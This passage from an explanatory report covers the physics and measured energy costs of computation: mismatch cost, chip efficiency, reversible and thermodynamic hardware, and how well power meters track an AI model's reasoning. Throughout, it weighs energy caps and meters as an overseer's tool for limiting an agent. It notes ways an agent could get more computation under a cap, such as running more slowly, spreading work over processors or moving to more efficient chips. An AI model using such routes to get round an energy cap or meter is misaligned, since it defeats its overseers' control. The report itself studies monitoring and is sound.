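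The fall in entropy is the Landauer part, which even an ideal machine must release. The other two parts together are the entropy production. Every device has some distribution of inputs for which it produces the least entropy, and the residual is what it produces even then. Mismatch cost is the extra entropy production when the actual inputs have a different distribution. In units of k, it equals

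D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)

where p is the actual distribution of inputs, q is the distribution that suits the device best, and p′ and q′ are what the operation turns them into. D measures how different two distributions are:

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The box with the sliding partition is a simple example because the operator sets the partition to match the odds she expects. The table shows the average heat, in units of kT, when she works so slowly that the residual is zero. Every bit ends as 0, so p′ and q′ are the same and the second D is zero.

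| Chance of a 0 that the device suits | Actual chance of a 0 | Landauer part | Mismatch cost | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

Two equally slow devices can therefore release very different amounts of heat while processing the same bits. A logically reversible operation, such as NOT, has no mismatch cost because it leaves D unchanged.

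Erasing correlated bits separately also wastes energy. If two cells hold copies of the same random bit, ideal erasers acting on each cell separately release kT ln 2 of heat per cell, or 2 kT ln 2 in total. But the entropy of the pair falls by only one bit, so half of the heat comes from entropy production.

### Why a clocked computer wastes energy

An ordinary digital computer repeats the same physical process on every clock tick. The distribution of states for which this process wastes the least energy stays the same from tick to tick, but the data change as the program runs. Wolpert and coworkers have shown that this makes some mismatch cost unavoidable unless the distribution of the machine's states has settled into a repeating pattern.

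Suppose a memory cell holds a random bit, and the machine sets it to 0 on two ticks in a row. A process designed for random bits wastes no energy on the first tick but wastes 0.69 kT on the second, because the cell is already 0. A process designed for a cell that is already 0 wastes nothing on the second tick but may waste a lot on the first. The best compromise is to design for a 75% chance of a 0, which wastes 0.14 kT on the first tick and 0.29 kT on the second.

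This comes close to a minimum amount of energy per step, but the amount isn't constant. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues review a study of a simple machine that reads strings of the letters a and b and checks that no more than two b's appear in a row. The machine's mismatch cost varied from one letter to the next in a pattern that nobody has yet explained.

Other theorems set a minimum for the whole entropy production. A thermodynamic speed limit, which holds under certain technical conditions, is

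entropy production ≥ k × d²/(2A)

Here d is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the machine's states, and A is the average number of jumps between states. For erasing a random bit, d is 1, so a memory that jumps ten times on average must produce at least 0.05k of entropy. These are physical jumps, such as a particle hopping between two wells, and they need not correspond to the steps of a program. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) derives a tighter limit. When the process is highly irreversible, this limit also depends only on the number of jumps.

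Thermodynamic uncertainty relations set a minimum on the entropy a system must produce to reach a given precision. Suppose a molecular clock in a steady state makes an average of 1,000 ticks in a given time, with a standard deviation of 10. In the simplest version of the relation, it must produce at least 2k × (1,000/10)² = 20,000k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This corresponds to 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 300 kelvin. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 tick raises the minimum a hundredfold.

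Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues argue that entropy production accounts for almost all the heat from real computers, and they call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing these machines. The heat is exactly the sum of the Landauer part and entropy production, and the Landauer part is a tiny fraction of the total, so the rest must be entropy production. If a computer runs the same kind of task repeatedly, the entropy of its memory may not fall at all from one cycle to the next, so Landauer's bound may not require it to release any heat.

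This argument doesn't explain where the entropy production comes from. In the one-bit examples, the mismatch cost is roughly as large as the Landauer part. A few kT per bit can't account for the energy used by computers that run at about a billion times the Landauer bound, so most of their heat probably belongs to the residual, which depends on the circuit details.

### Programs that stop when they are done

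Many theorems in stochastic thermodynamics apply to processes that last a fixed time, but a search program may stop as soon as it finds a good enough plan. *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (Manzano, Kardeş and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the average mismatch cost of such programs.

Manzano and colleagues derive a lower bound with two terms. One compares the likely states of the machine when it stops with those of a related computation that runs backwards in time. The other accounts for steps that can happen in only one direction and for machines that always start in the same state. Neither term is a fixed amount multiplied by the number of steps, so an engineer could not work out the bound for a search by counting its steps alone. They tested their results on simulated machines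 that read one bit at a time, such as one that checks whether a binary number is divisible by four.

Abeywardena and Draper (2026), in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, calculated mismatch costs for a more practical program. It repairs messages that have lost some of their bits, as a mobile phone's receiver does. In their example, a sender encodes four bits of data as seven, and the receiver fills in the missing ones by repeatedly passing messages between two small subroutines, one for the seven bits and one for three checks on them. Even this small program can be in about 4.2 million different states.

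The total mismatch cost is

C_total = C_main + r × (7 C_bit + 3 C_check)

where r is the number of rounds, C_main is the cost of the main program, and C_bit and C_check are the costs of running each subroutine once. The part for the subroutines is therefore proportional to the number of rounds, which looks like the link between energy and computation that an overseer would want. However, it follows from assumptions in the model. The program always runs for the maximum number of rounds, and every call to a subroutine has the same distribution of inputs.

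Abeywardena and Draper also found that energy use changed with the hardware, even when the program went through exactly the same steps, and that it differed between messages the program could repair and those it couldn't. They left out the energy used by memory, which they say can dominate in real systems.

### Energy held and energy spent

Another law of physics links energy to the number of operations, but it concerns the energy a computer contains instead of the energy it turns into heat. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a quantum system can change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

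operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

A system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one joule, the limit is about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) points out that dividing the energy among more gates doesn't raise the total rate, because each gate then runs more slowly.

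The computer keeps this energy as it runs. A frictionless pendulum would swing forever with the energy from its first push, and more energy would make it move faster through its lowest point. Similarly, an ideal computer that held one joule could perform 6 × 10³³ operations every second for a year and still hold one joule. A power meter measures the energy flowing into a machine, so it would not detect these operations.

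The bound is also far too high to restrain an agent. If an overseer gave an agent a one-joule battery, the bound would allow vastly more operations than any existing computer could perform with that energy.

### No fixed price per step

These results mean there is no universal number of joules per step. On a particular chip at a fixed speed, each step may use a fairly steady amount of energy, which an overseer could measure. But that figure would not apply to another chip, or to the same chip at a different speed.

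An agent that controls its own speed could also use less energy per step by running more slowly. When N steps run one after another in time t, the friction heat is aN²/t, where a is a constant, so an agent with a hundred times as long could take ten times as many steps for the same friction heat. Spreading the work evenly over a hundred processors would have the same effect without taking any longer. An overseer would therefore have to know the machine's speed, number of processors, design and error rate to estimate the number of steps from an energy meter reading.

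## How much computation a joule buys

The energy per step is easy to estimate for a known chip running at full speed, because manufacturers publish the chip's top speed and maximum power. An overseer can use these figures to estimate how much computation a limit in joules allows.

### Energy per operation on a current chip

Blackwell Ultra is a graphics processor (GPU) for AI that went on sale in 2025. NVIDIA rates it at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15 million billion arithmetic operations per second, and up to 1,400 watts. An operation here is one addition or one multiplication. At full speed and full power, each takes

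1,400 / (15 × 10¹⁵) = 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

This is about 33 million times the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin.

The figure depends on the number format. The 15 petaFLOPS apply to NVFP4, which stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip reaches only 5 petaFLOPS, so each operation takes 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 98 million times the bound.

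Rubin, the 2026 successor to Blackwell Ultra, is faster in both formats. Some comparisons in NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet use an assumed power of 1,800 watts per GPU, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about the same figure. The table uses this figure as the assumed power draw in every format.

| Number format | Petaflops | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
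|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 35 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 18 million |
| 8-bit | 17.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 36 million |
| 16-bit | 4 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 160 million |
| 32-bit | 0.13 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 billion |
| 64-bit | 0.033 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19 billion |

The energy per operation varies a thousandfold on a single chip. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use about a billion times the bound, a figure between those in the 16-bit and 32-bit rows.

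All these figures are best cases. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that groups of GPUs training AI models achieve 45% to 55% of their theoretical speed. The equipment around the chips also needs power. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs that can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. That is 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 40% more than for the chip alone.

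### Where the energy goes

A chip represents a bit by the voltage on a wire and the transistors connected to it. To change a 0 to a 1, the chip charges the wire. If it does this by suddenly connecting the wire to a supply at voltage V, the supply delivers CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt). Half of this energy turns into heat at once in the resistance of the wire and the switching transistor. The other half turns into heat when the wire discharges to 0.

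Suppose a wire a few micrometres long has a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and the chip runs at 0.7 volts. Charging and discharging the wire once releases 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules of heat, which is 170,000 times the Landauer bound. One 4-bit operation on Blackwell Ultra uses enough energy to charge and discharge about 190 such wires.

Some of this energy keeps the signal above thermal noise. The chance that random thermal motion supplies an energy E at a given moment is roughly e^(−E/kT). Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors. If each switched a billion times a second, together they would switch about 6.6 × 10²⁷ times a year. Limiting the expected errors to one a year would then take about 64 kT per signal. This is 92 times the Landauer bound, but the wire in the example uses more than 1,800 times 64 kT.

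Designers can't close that gap just by lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it also produces heat. At 300 kelvin, lowering the control voltage of an ordinary transistor by 60 millivolts reduces this leakage at most tenfold. In a chip with a very low supply voltage, the "on" and "off" voltages are therefore so close together that the transistors either leak a lot or switch slowly.

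Moving data takes energy too, especially over long wires, which hold more charge than short ones. The arithmetic circuits can also sit idle while they wait for data. Blackwell Ultra can read 8 terabytes per second from its main memory, so it has to perform 1,875 operations on every byte it reads to reach its top speed. A language model that writes text for a single user uses each of its stored numbers for about one multiplication and one addition per token. A byte holds two 4-bit numbers, so the chip performs about four operations per byte, which limits it to about 0.2% of its top speed. If it still drew half its maximum power, each operation would take more than 200 times as much energy as the specifications suggest. Companies avoid much of this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each number once and uses it for all of them.

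Living cells come much closer to the Landauer bound. According to *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, the energy that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, use to decode genetic information is within a factor of ten of the bound. But a ribosome adds at most about 20 amino acids per second, while a transistor can switch billions of times per second.

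### Why published gaps differ so much

Litowitz and colleagues calculate that current AI hardware uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy. This ratio is more than a trillion times larger than the ratio for one 4-bit operation, because they compare the energy used for a whole token with the minimum energy for erasing a few bits.

They start from an estimate that a language model uses 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, to produce one token. For the minimum, they assume that each token requires the erasure of 12 bits:

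12 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ = 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

1.8 / (3.4 × 10⁻²⁰) = 5.2 × 10¹⁹

The arithmetic is correct, and the energy estimate isn't critical. Litowitz and colleagues give a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, which puts the gap at 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰.

The 12 bits are harder to justify. A model that chooses from 100,000 possible tokens can convey at most 16.6 bits per token, and ordinary English conveys about 3 to 5. Litowitz and colleagues choose 12 as a working estimate, arguing that the model has to evaluate every possible token. But these figures measure how much information a token carries, not how much the model must erase to produce it. A model that keeps its prompt and adds a token to the end loses no information, so it doesn't have to erase any bits. Twelve bits would be a reasonable allowance for deleting the token later.

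A real chip erases far more than 12 bits per token. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, each of which erases many bits in the chip's circuits. The table shows how the gap depends on the number of bits, with the energy fixed at 1.8 joules.

| Random bits erased per token | Minimum energy | Energy used / minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No finite ratio |
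| 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹² (one per operation) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ J | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ (a thousand per operation) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ J | 6 × 10⁵ |

Litowitz and colleagues also say that a modern logic gate uses roughly a thousand to a million times the Landauer bound each time it switches. An engineer can use this ratio to judge how much energy a better switch could save if the rest of the chip stayed the same. The ratio per arithmetic operation is larger because an operation involves many gates, plus wires and memory. The ratio per token also depends on the model, since a model that needed fewer operations per token would use less energy on the same chip.

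Physics allows enormous gains in efficiency in principle, but better switches could provide a factor of a million at most. The rest of the 5 × 10¹⁹ gain would have to come from avoiding most of the trillion operations or making them reversible. Much of a neural network's arithmetic is nearly reversible already, because its basic step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. If the machine keeps both numbers, it can undo the step by subtracting the product, apart from rounding error.

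### What a kilowatt-hour allows

If an overseer caps an agent's energy at one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules), the agent can run a Blackwell Ultra chip at full power for 43 minutes. The table shows how much computation the cap allows on different hardware.

| Use of the energy | Amount for one kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations on Blackwell Ultra | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4-bit operations on Blackwell Ultra | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
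| 4-bit operations on Rubin, chip only | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4-bit operations on Rubin, whole data centre | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Erasures of random bits at the Landauer bound, 300 kelvin | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Ideal reversible steps | No fixed limit |

The rows count different things, so the agent could not simply swap an arithmetic operation for a bit erasure. The last row has no number because ideal reversible steps have no minimum energy.

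How much computation the cap allows therefore depends on the hardware. Even for particular hardware, the top speed on the specification sheet gives only an upper limit. At 10¹² operations per token, the Blackwell Ultra row for 4-bit numbers would allow 39 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, but at 1.8 joules per token, a kilowatt-hour produces only 2 million.

### How fast the figure is rising

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had been growing by about 40% a year. Newer chips have roughly kept up this pace. The table gives trillions of operations per joule for four generations of chips, calculated from their maximum speed and maximum power.

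| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations | 4-bit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2022 | 2.9 | – |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

From Hopper to Rubin, the number of 8-bit operations per joule grew 3.4-fold in four years, or 36% a year. But Blackwell Ultra was less efficient than Blackwell at 8-bit operations, because it had a higher maximum power and the same 8-bit speed.

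Advertised gains are often larger because they compare different kinds of calculation. NVIDIA describes Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as Hopper, but this compares Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed with Hopper's 8-bit speed. Blackwell Ultra also draws twice as much power, so it does 3.75 times as many operations per joule, or only 1.25 times as many when both chips use 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware says that Rubin's 4-bit speed of 50 petaFLOPS is 3.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra. Rubin's figure is for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers, but Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaFLOPS is not. On the same kind of calculation, Rubin is 2.3 times as fast and does 1.8 times as many operations per joule.

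Using numbers with fewer bits could still be a real gain for an agent. NVIDIA says that accuracy with NVFP4, its 4-bit format, is often within about 1% of accuracy with 8-bit numbers. If 4-bit operations on Rubin can replace 8-bit operations on Hopper, the gain over four years is 6.8-fold, or about 61% a year. But designers can halve the number of bits at most twice more, from four to two and then to one.

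With a fixed energy cap, these rates compound. The table shows how much more computation the same cap would allow after five years.

| Basis | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Rubin, 8-bit on both | 36% | 4.6 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 40% | 5.4 times |
| Hopper with 8-bit numbers to Rubin with 4-bit numbers | 61% | 11 times |

If the number of operations per joule grew 40% a year, an overseer who wanted to hold an agent to the same number of operations would have to lower its energy cap from 1 kilowatt-hour to 0.19 kilowatt-hours over five years.

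Better software also increases what a joule can achieve. Litowitz and colleagues cite an analysis by Appenzeller in which the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of language models fell a thousandfold between late 2021 and late 2024, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens. Lower profit margins account for part of the drop, but better chips, smaller number formats, more efficient software and smaller models with the same ability also reduced the energy per token. A cap that allows five times as many operations may therefore allow much more than five times as much useful deliberation.

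In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They added up the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires and the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate was a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. At that limit, each operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer bound.

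Rubin performs 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 240 times below that limit, so newer chips have neither reached nor disproved it. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the industry would reach the limit in about 16 years. Progress may slow well before then, and Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that it will slow soon because engineers have already made the easiest improvements.

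### Chips that recycle their energy

Reversible chips could raise the limit for CMOS, because they recover part of the CV² that ordinary chips turn into heat. A reversible chip raises the voltage on a wire gradually, instead of connecting the wire suddenly to a fixed voltage. The heat is then about CV² × RC/τ, by the friction formula for a slow gate, where R is the resistance and τ is the time the voltage takes to rise. If τ is ten times RC, the chip releases about a tenth of CV² as heat while charging the wire, instead of half.

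The charge later flows back to a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, and the chip reuses it. To recover the charge, the chip has to lower the wire's voltage gradually too, which it can do only if something else in the circuit still determines whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Reversible logic preserves that information.

Vaire Computing, a London company, has built a test chip of this kind called Ice River. In simulations done before the chip arrived, the resonator saved 50% of the energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May, Kahn (2025) reported that the company's first tests suggested it could halve the electricity for many computations, but that nobody had independently verified the results.

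The measured saving was smaller than the simulations had predicted. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The simulations had predicted a factor of 2. If this factor is the energy a conventional circuit uses divided by the energy Ice River uses, the savings are 29% for the adder, which agrees with Science News, and 44% for the capacitor array.

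A 30% saving means that each joule powers about 1.4 times as many operations, roughly the improvement ordinary chips make in a year. Ice River contains only simple circuits, such as adders and shift registers. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that these were deliberately unoptimized. The chip's 22-nanometre manufacturing process is several generations older than that of current GPUs. The test therefore shows that the chip can recover energy, but not that it can compete with a GPU.

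Larger savings would require slower chips. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), Earley says that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. This must refer to energy per second, because a chip at half speed also performs half as many operations. Two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip using half the power.

By the same rule, a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips, unless the circuits improved. Quanta Magazine notes that AI is a promising use for such chips because many of its calculations can run in parallel, and that slow, cool chips can sit closer together. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer, told Science News that dense packing could make up for the lower speed but would raise the price.

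Von Hippel cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, far above the measured factor of 1.4. Von Hippel also says that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Vaire wants existing programs to run on its chips unchanged. If it succeeds, an agent could move to such a chip and do more computation within the same energy cap without new software.

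### Computers that use thermal noise

Digital chips use signals much stronger than thermal noise, whereas thermodynamic computers use that noise to drive the calculation. They compute with fluctuating physical quantities, such as the voltages in a circuit, whose typical energies are close to kT.

Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated such a computer on an ordinary digital one. It had 74 fluctuating units, and the state x of each unit changed according to

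rate of change of x = −μ × (slope of V) + noise

Here V is the energy of the whole system, and μ sets how quickly the units respond. The units tend to move towards lower energy, while noise moves them randomly. V depends on how strongly the units influence each other and on the picture the computer has to classify, so a designer can choose the strengths of these influences to make the units drift towards the right answer.

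The task was to recognize handwritten digits. Whitelam first trained an ordinary neural network with 74 nodes, one for each unit in the simulated computer. For each picture, he then defined an ideal path along which the units would move towards the values of the network's nodes. He used almost a million of these paths to adjust the influences between the units, making the computer more likely to follow them. To classify a new picture, the computer runs for a fixed time, and whichever of its ten output units has the highest value gives the answer. With existing electrical circuits of this type, a run would take about a fifth of a microsecond.

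The simulated computer recognized 92.0% of the digits when Whitelam averaged ten runs per picture, and 91.7% with a single run. The neural network recognized 97.3%. Whitelam estimates that a physical version of the thermodynamic computer would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of the digital calculation. Nobody has built such a device, and the simulated one made about three times as many mistakes as the neural network, so the energy comparison is not between equally accurate computers. Training would still take place on a digital computer.

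Some physical prototypes exist. Normal Computing, an American company, built a circuit board with eight coupled electrical cells and used their random fluctuations to invert matrices, a common operation in statistics. The method worked in hardware, but at a scale far too small to replace a GPU.

Extropic, another company, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a computer design for AI. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that the design could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as current computers for certain AI calculations. That figure also comes from simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away, according to IO+.

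| Hardware | Energy efficiency compared with ordinary chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vaire's Ice River | About 1.4 times | Measurement on a test chip |
| Vaire's resonator | 2 times | Simulation |
| Reversible chips in general | Up to 4,000 times | Theoretical estimates |
| Extropic and MIT's design | Up to 10,000 times, for certain tasks | Simulation |
| Whitelam's digit recognizer | More than 10 million times | Estimate based on a simulation |

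A thermodynamic computer would also make operations per joule a poor measure of an agent's computation. Its units drift and jitter towards an answer, so there are no additions or multiplications to count. An overseer could only compare the energy the computer uses for a whole task with the energy a digital chip uses for the same task.

If Extropic's factor of 10,000 applied to everything an agent did, the agent could do 10,000 times as much computation under a fixed energy cap. Ordinary efficiency gains of 40% a year would take about 27 years to achieve the same increase. But the factor would probably apply to only part of the work. If 90% of an agent's energy went to calculations that suited the new hardware and the rest went to work that stayed on ordinary chips, its total energy use would fall only about tenfold.

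## What a power meter shows about an AI system's reasoning

Almost every operation on today's chips uses far more energy than the physical minimum, so a power meter can't tell us the minimum energy a computation requires. Measured energy may still be a useful proxy for how much a system computes. If a known model on a known chip used the same energy for every token, an overseer could work out the length of its reasoning from its electricity use. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that this method works well under some conditions and badly under others.

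### Where to put the meter

Most researchers measure energy with a sensor built into the graphics processor. Many of these sensors keep a running total, so the energy for an answer is the reading at the end minus the reading at the start. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this method and includes the power the chip draws when idle. Siddiqui and colleagues subtracted idle power, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

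Other estimates multiply the chip's maximum rated power by the running time instead of using a sensor. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, found that this can overestimate the energy by a factor of up to 4.1, because chips rarely draw their maximum power.

A chip sensor also doesn't measure the power used by the rest of the server. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) combined chip sensors with a meter for the whole server. It had two Blackwell GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output). The table shows the average power while the model worked on programming tasks.

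| Part of the server | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
| Two CPUs | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 W | 19.5% |

The GPU sensors alone would have missed 44% of the energy. That share stayed between 41% and 45% for every kind of work Luo and colleagues tried, so an overseer who knew the server could correct for it.

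A server meter leaves out the energy used to cool the building and run idle spare machines. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) included both for Google's Gemini assistant in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They added up the energy of all the machines that served Gemini, scaled the total up for cooling and other overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules.

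| Component | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| CPUs and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |

Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of the data centres lowered the figure to 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training, outside networks or the user's own device.

To get their median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Their figure therefore does not show how much more energy a hard question takes than an easy one sent to the same model. The energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models, so an overseer who used the previous year's figure to convert Google's electricity use into prompts would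 have been wrong by a factor of 33.

Metering more of the system makes the energy figure more complete, but no closer to a measure of reasoning. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), which metered a small computer board, acknowledges that such a reading covers all the electricity the board uses, not just "useful computational work".

### One answer alone and in a batch

Two public benchmarks show how much a model's measured energy use depends on the test method. AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, tests every model on the same type of GPU, one request at a time. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan, keeps the GPU busy with many requests at once, as a commercial service would. Both focus on GPU energy, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks' results for Llama 3.1 70B differ by a factor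 of six.

Measurements by Luo and colleagues show that batching spreads the energy for reading the model's parameters over many requests. The arithmetic per token stays the same, at about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion for this model.

| | One request at a time | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 54 billion | 54 billion |
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 48 | 1,494 |
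| Power of the whole server | about 1,430 W | 1,375 W |
| Energy per token | 29.8 J | 0.92 J |
| Energy for an answer of 1,000 tokens | 29,800 J | 920 J |

The same answer registers 32 times as much energy when the model writes it alone as when it is also serving other users. If those users stopped sending requests, the energy reading for an agent's reasoning could rise steeply even though the agent was doing nothing different.

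Batching may not account for the whole factor of 32. The single requests were maths problems with long solutions, while the batched requests were ordinary chat, and long texts need more memory traffic per token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the effect of batch size separately and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

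Batching also makes it hard to say how much energy one answer took, because the meter gives a single total for the batch. The ML.ENERGY benchmark divides the total as follows:

energy per answer = (total energy / total tokens) × average tokens per answer

This method assigns the same energy to every token in a run. It gives a fair average, but it can't show that one user's question took more energy per token than another's.

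### Answers with and without extended reasoning

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B with this feature on and off, using the same 90 problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, and 500 mostly easier ones from MATH-500.

| Problems | Reasoning | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
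| AIME | On | 10,506 | 313 kJ |
| AIME | Off | 5,991 | 178 kJ |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 53.6 kJ |
| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 44.2 kJ |

On AIME, the model wrote 75% more tokens in one mode than in the other and used 76% more energy. Energy per token differed by less than 0.4%. When one model answers one request at a time on one server, its energy use is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens it writes.

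Energy use tracks the number of tokens less closely when the server handles many requests at once. Chung, Wu and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B chatting without reasoning and answering graduate-level science questions with reasoning. The science answers had 11 times as many tokens but took 23 times as much energy, 2,192 joules against 95. The model stores data about the text so far in the GPU's memory, and long answers fill that memory. The GPU could handle 512 chats at once but only 128 science questions, so each token in the science answers took about twice as much energy.

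Comparisons between different models give larger and more varied ratios. According to Fortune (2025), the AI Energy Score project found that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. A model's size doesn't predict its energy use well. On the project's leaderboard of December 2025, SmolLM3-3B used 12.8 watt-hours per query, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has more than four times as many parameters, used 9.5. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that a model with 0.8 billion parameters that reasons by default used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models.

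Whether the extra energy leads to better answers depends on the task. In *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. They compared the ordinary versions with versions trained to reason and with a voting method that takes the most common of five answers from an ordinary model. The table gives average energy use as a multiple of the ordinary version's.

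| Tasks | Trained to reason | Voting among five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.66 | 2.63 |
| Programming | 10.4 | 2.01 |
| Common sense | 1.08 | 4.69 |

In maths, reasoning was worth the energy. The smallest reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.2% of MATH-500 using 135 watt-hours. The largest ordinary model, with 32 billion, solved 45.7% using 425 watt-hours. On common-sense questions, however, the smallest ordinary model beat the reasoning models of its own size and the next size up. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that the standard model Qwen 2.5 was about as accurate as the reasoning model Cogito 70B, with less than a third of the carbon emissions.

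Voting improved accuracy very little for the energy it used. With voting, the model wrote five times as many tokens, but on maths and programming it used only two to three times as much energy, because the GPU worked on the five answers in parallel.

High energy use can also be a sign that a model is stuck. A model that repeats the same failed argument for 20,000 tokens uses a lot of energy but deliberates very little. Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote more tokens when their answers were wrong than when they were right, because they repeated themselves or strayed from the problem.

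An overseer who watched only the power in watts would hardly notice any of this. In the same experiments, voting raised the average power by about 5%, and reasoning slightly lowered it. The extra energy came almost entirely from longer running times.

### Estimating tokens from joules

With enough information about the server, energy and tokens predict each other well. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) tested a formula of this form on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

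E = c × (input tokens) + (a/b + f) × (output tokens)

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, and c, a and f are constants for each model and GPU. The formula predicted GPU energy per query with an average error of about 10% over 270 configurations per model. Input tokens have their own rate because the model processes a whole prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. An overseer could invert the formula to estimate the amount of output from the energy, but would need to know the batch size and the length of the prompts.

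The errors are much larger if other programs share the GPU. *ATEST* (2026), which describes a method for deciding how many answers a model should sample, tested an energy model calibrated in advance. The energy model's error was 26% on an idle GPU and 283% on a heavily loaded one. Adding live data on the GPU's state cut the error at high load to 55%, but the error at medium load was still 130%.

### Agents that call a model many times

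An AI agent often calls its model dozens of times during a task and uses other software in between. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B as an agent on 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each took about 2,989 kilojoules, nearly ten times as much as an AIME problem with reasoning.

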